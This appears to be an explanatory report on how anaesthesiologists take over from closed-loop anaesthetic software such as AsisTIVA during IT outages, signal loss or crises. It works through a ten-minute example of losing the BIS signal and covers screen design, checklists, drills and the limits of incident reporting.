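The blood bank had lost its records of patients' blood groups, so staff kept transfusions to a minimum and sent patients who might need complicated surgery to other hospitals. An anaesthesiologist there might have dosed propofol by hand easily but struggled to treat a major bleed. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes failures of paging systems and of networked fridges, the latter affecting the supply of blood products. After an attack on Ascension, an American hospital group, runners carried printed scans to surgeons in the operating room. Ascension took 37 days to restore operations, according to the American Hospital Association.

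On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). It found that 321 services recovered within six hours and 43 took more than two days. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff turned to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Penn Medicine in Philadelphia rescheduled nearly a whole day of nonessential procedures and focused on its sickest patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Behind the scenes at Penn Medicine during the global tech meltdown* (2024).

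None of these accounts describes a closed-loop anaesthetic. But AsisTIVA runs on a general-purpose computer, so a similar update could stop it if that computer used the affected software. The pumps and monitors are separate devices, and according to PMDA's review, the anaesthesiologist can leave the failed software as it is and operate the pumps directly.

Remote supervision is more vulnerable. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a maternity ward where a cyberattack cut off the alerts that staff normally received outside the labour rooms. The bedside monitors still worked, but the ward had to station a nurse in every room to watch them. In a similar outage, a hospital that supervised several automated anaesthetics from a control room would suddenly need an anaesthesiologist in each operating room. Such outages can also happen without an attack. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central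 Surveillance Data* analyses a heart intensive care unit that lost its central monitoring data in January 2026 when a data link failed.

Even a planned outage can delay prescriptions. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its information system for about 90 minutes at night, with four emergency operations in progress. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through a backup program, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average to carry out. Anaesthesiologists keep their most urgent drugs in the room, so they need not wait for those during such an outage.

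A loss of power or piped gas is more dangerous, because a patient who has had a muscle relaxant depends on the ventilator. Ventilators and pumps usually have batteries, but a desktop computer may not. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' *Checkout Procedures of Anesthesia Apparatus* calls for a self-inflating bag and a spare oxygen cylinder at a pressure of at least 5 MPa, about a third of full. At that pressure, a common 500-litre cylinder holds about 170 litres, enough for 34 minutes at 5 litres a minute.

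### Anaphylaxis and major bleeding

In a crisis, the loop may be working as designed, but holding BIS at 50 is no longer the priority. Muscle relaxants are among the more common triggers of anaphylaxis during anaesthesia, so a system that infuses rocuronium could keep giving the drug that caused the reaction. The anaesthesiologist has to stop that infusion while giving adrenaline and fluid. AsisTIVA lets the anaesthesiologist do this by switching rocuronium to manual control and leaving propofol and remifentanil automatic.

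Propofol probably needs manual control when a patient is in shock, because an ordinary dose produces a higher concentration than usual and lowers the blood pressure further. The bispectral index (BIS) may also fall because the brain is getting too little blood, which would make the index a poor guide to the dose. A noradrenaline loop can hide a bleed by keeping the blood pressure steady until the pump reaches its limit, so the anaesthesiologist may have to take over when the patient has little reserve left.

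### Ten minutes without BIS

Losing the BIS signal is a simpler problem that shows what a takeover involves. Suppose a 70 kg patient is 90 minutes into bowel surgery, and for the past half hour the loop has given propofol at about 6.0 mg/kg/h and remifentanil at 0.15 micrograms/kg/min. An electrode then starts to peel off the forehead, and BIS reads falsely high for two minutes. The loop raises propofol to 7.5 mg/kg/h before the reading disappears. The software sounds an alarm and holds the last rate.

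| Minute | What the anaesthesiologist does | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the alarm and the operating mode | No BIS; the loop is holding propofol at 7.5 mg/kg/h |
| 0–1 | Checks the patient and asks the surgeon what is happening | Heart rate 62, MAP 74 mmHg, no sweating or tears; one twitch on the train-of-four test |
| 1–2 | Follows both lines from syringe to vein | Correct syringes, both pumps running, no leak or swelling at the cannula |
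| 2–3 | Reads the recent doses and predicted concentrations | Propofol was at 6.0 until two minutes before the alarm; predicted brain concentration 3.0 micrograms/ml |
| 3 | Switches both drugs to manual | Propofol 6.0 mg/kg/h (42 ml/h), remifentanil 0.15 micrograms/kg/min (6.3 ml/h) |
| 4–6 | Checks the BIS cable and electrodes | One electrode is loose; a nurse brings a new sensor |
| 7 | Raises remifentanil before the surgeon pulls on the bowel | Heart rate and pressure stay steady |
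| 8–10 | Watches the new BIS signal | BIS 47 with good signal quality for two minutes |
| 10 | Returns to automatic control | The loop starts from the current manual rates |

The normal heart rate and pressure are only mildly reassuring, because remifentanil can suppress an awake patient's response to surgery. With a single twitch left, the patient may also be unable to move. The best evidence of unconsciousness is therefore that propofol has been reaching the vein at a rate that had kept BIS near 50, which is why the line check comes so early.

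The anaesthesiologist chooses 6.0 because the loop raised the rate to 7.5 in response to a false reading. That increase delivered only 3.5 mg of extra propofol in two minutes, but it would deliver another 105 mg over the next hour.

Remifentanil also switches to manual control, although its pump is working. PMDA explains that AsisTIVA calculates the remifentanil dose from the automatic propofol dose, so it cannot automate remifentanil alone. Rocuronium can stay automatic because its dose depends on the twitch count.

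If the patient then needs more propofol, increasing the infusion rate alone works slowly. Cook and Nimmo point out that raising the concentration requires a bolus followed by a faster infusion, and that both are hard to calculate. In the Marsh model, a common TCI model, propofol first spreads through a volume of 0.228 litres per kilogram, or 16 litres in this patient, so going from 3.0 to 3.5 micrograms/ml requires a bolus of about 8 mg. An infusion of roughly 7 mg/kg/h then follows.

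A TCI pump does this calculation itself, but only if it has a record of the earlier doses. If the anaesthesiologist starts a new TCI program with a target of 3.0, the pump calculates the dose for a patient who has had no propofol. It gives a loading dose of about 48 mg, which would briefly double the concentration in the blood, and then infuses too fast.

If the line check finds a disconnected cannula, the predicted concentrations are too high because they include drug that never reached the patient. Remifentanil's effect halves within three or four minutes and propofol's more slowly, so the patient may soon wake while unable to move. The anaesthesiologist should immediately give propofol by hand through another vein, then repair the line or turn on a vapour.

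An advantage of vapour is that the exhaled concentration confirms delivery. But vapour takes a few minutes to build up, and Cook and Nimmo warn that one drug may wear off before the other takes effect. Vapour delivery can also fail. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* cites an analysis of 81 incidents consistent with awareness, 16 of which were due to failed vapour delivery.

### What the screen has to show

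The anaesthesiologist in this example made the right choice in three minutes because the screen showed the necessary information. If it had displayed only the current infusion rate, the anaesthesiologist would have chosen 7.5 mg/kg/h.

| Decision | Information it requires |
|---|---|
| Whether to take over | Operating mode, and the time since the loop last changed a dose |
| Whether the last rate is safe to continue | Half an hour of doses, plotted beside BIS and its signal quality |
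| Whether the patient needs a bolus | Predicted concentrations in the blood and brain |
| What to enter on the pump | The average recent rate, in the pump's own units |
| Whether the drug is arriving | Pump pressure and volume delivered, followed by a look at the cannula |

PMDA's labelled picture of the AsisTIVA screen shows most of this, including the operating mode, the dosing history, trends in BIS and circulation, and target and predicted concentrations. It has no label for signal quality or an average recent rate.

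If the computer itself fails, this screen goes dark. Nihon Kohden told PMDA that the necessary information would still be available on the monitors and pumps. That is true of the current BIS and infusion rates, but a pump without TCI software doesn't calculate a brain concentration. Writing down the rates and predicted concentrations every 15 minutes would be an easy backup and would make the anaesthesiologist look at them.

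### Checklists and drills

The best trial evidence for checklists comes from simulated crises. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 scenarios, including anaphylaxis and severe bleeding. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps when they had a checklist for the crisis and 23% when they worked from memory. The effect is large, but the teams knew they were in a simulation, and somebody has to recognise a crisis before picking up the right card. A card for a failed loop would help after the BIS alarm in the example, but not if the BIS falsely read 50 and nobody questioned it.

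One British hospital introduced a checklist for intravenous anaesthesia, *PRESS (Propofol, Remifentanil, Electricity/EEG, Setup and Setting) to Start*. Its developers note that an anaesthetic machine limits the concentration of vapour and stops two vapours running together, whereas staff could load any drug into a TCI pump. NAP5 also led to British guidelines, available from the intravenous anaesthesia society SIVA. NAP5 recommended keeping the cannula visible wherever practical. SALG adds that later guidance accepts this is not always possible, and advises inspecting the site at once if the drugs have less effect than expected.

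There is less evidence on outage drills. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes exercises in which clinicians talked through failures of laboratory equipment, scans and records. They recalled earlier outages as chaotic, with no protocol and nobody who seemed to be in charge, and senior staff proposed action cards like those for other major incidents. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* advises teams that run heart-lung machines to plan for working without connected devices. Judging by its title, the letter *Perioperative pandemic protocols are also useful during a cyber-attack system downtime* (Fremming, Ringenberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Nebraska anaesthesiology department found its pandemic plans useful when a cyberattack took systems down.

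A limited search found no trial of whether such drills protect patients. A short, useful drill for a closed loop would be to disconnect the BIS cable in a simulator and time how long the anaesthesiologist takes to set a reasonable manual dose. Repeating the drill with a disconnected propofol line would show whether they check the vein before trusting the predicted concentration.

### Reports without a count of uses

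A case report proves that a failure can happen. It can't show how often, because the number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times r$$

*N* is the number of times staff used the equipment, *p* is the risk of failure per use, and *r* is the share of failures reported. Ten reports could come from 10,000 uses with a failure risk of 1 in 100 if staff report a tenth of failures, or from a million uses with a risk of 1 in 50,000 if they report half. The finding that pumps caused 53 of 1,029 equipment incidents has the same limitation, because it gives the pumps' share of the reports and not the risk that a pump will fail each time it is used.

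Knowing *N* is not enough if *r* is very low. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* searched staff reports from 647,000 anaesthetics and found seven cases of awareness, or one in about 92,000. Interview studies find one or two cases per thousand, a rate that would have produced roughly 650 to 1,300 cases here, so the staff reports included about 1% of them at best. The researchers also suspected under-reporting.

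NAP5 ran a separate survey of ordinary practice to estimate how often each technique was used. In operating rooms, target-controlled infusion of propofol accounted for 5.3% of anaesthetics but 10.3% of awareness reports, a ratio of 1.9. Because there were only 14 reports, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.3, allowing only for chance. For anaesthetics that used both vapour and a propofol infusion, the ratio was about 16 (the published 17 comes from rounded percentages). That figure is based on only seven reports, and Cook and Nimmo suspect that the survey missed some changes from vapour to propofol.

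Closed-loop software could make this counting much easier by recording every hour of automatic control and every switch to manual, so that the anaesthesiologist would only need to add the reason. Hospitals that pooled these logs could compare failures between systems and see how long each takeover lasted. Failures that nobody noticed would still be missing from the logs.
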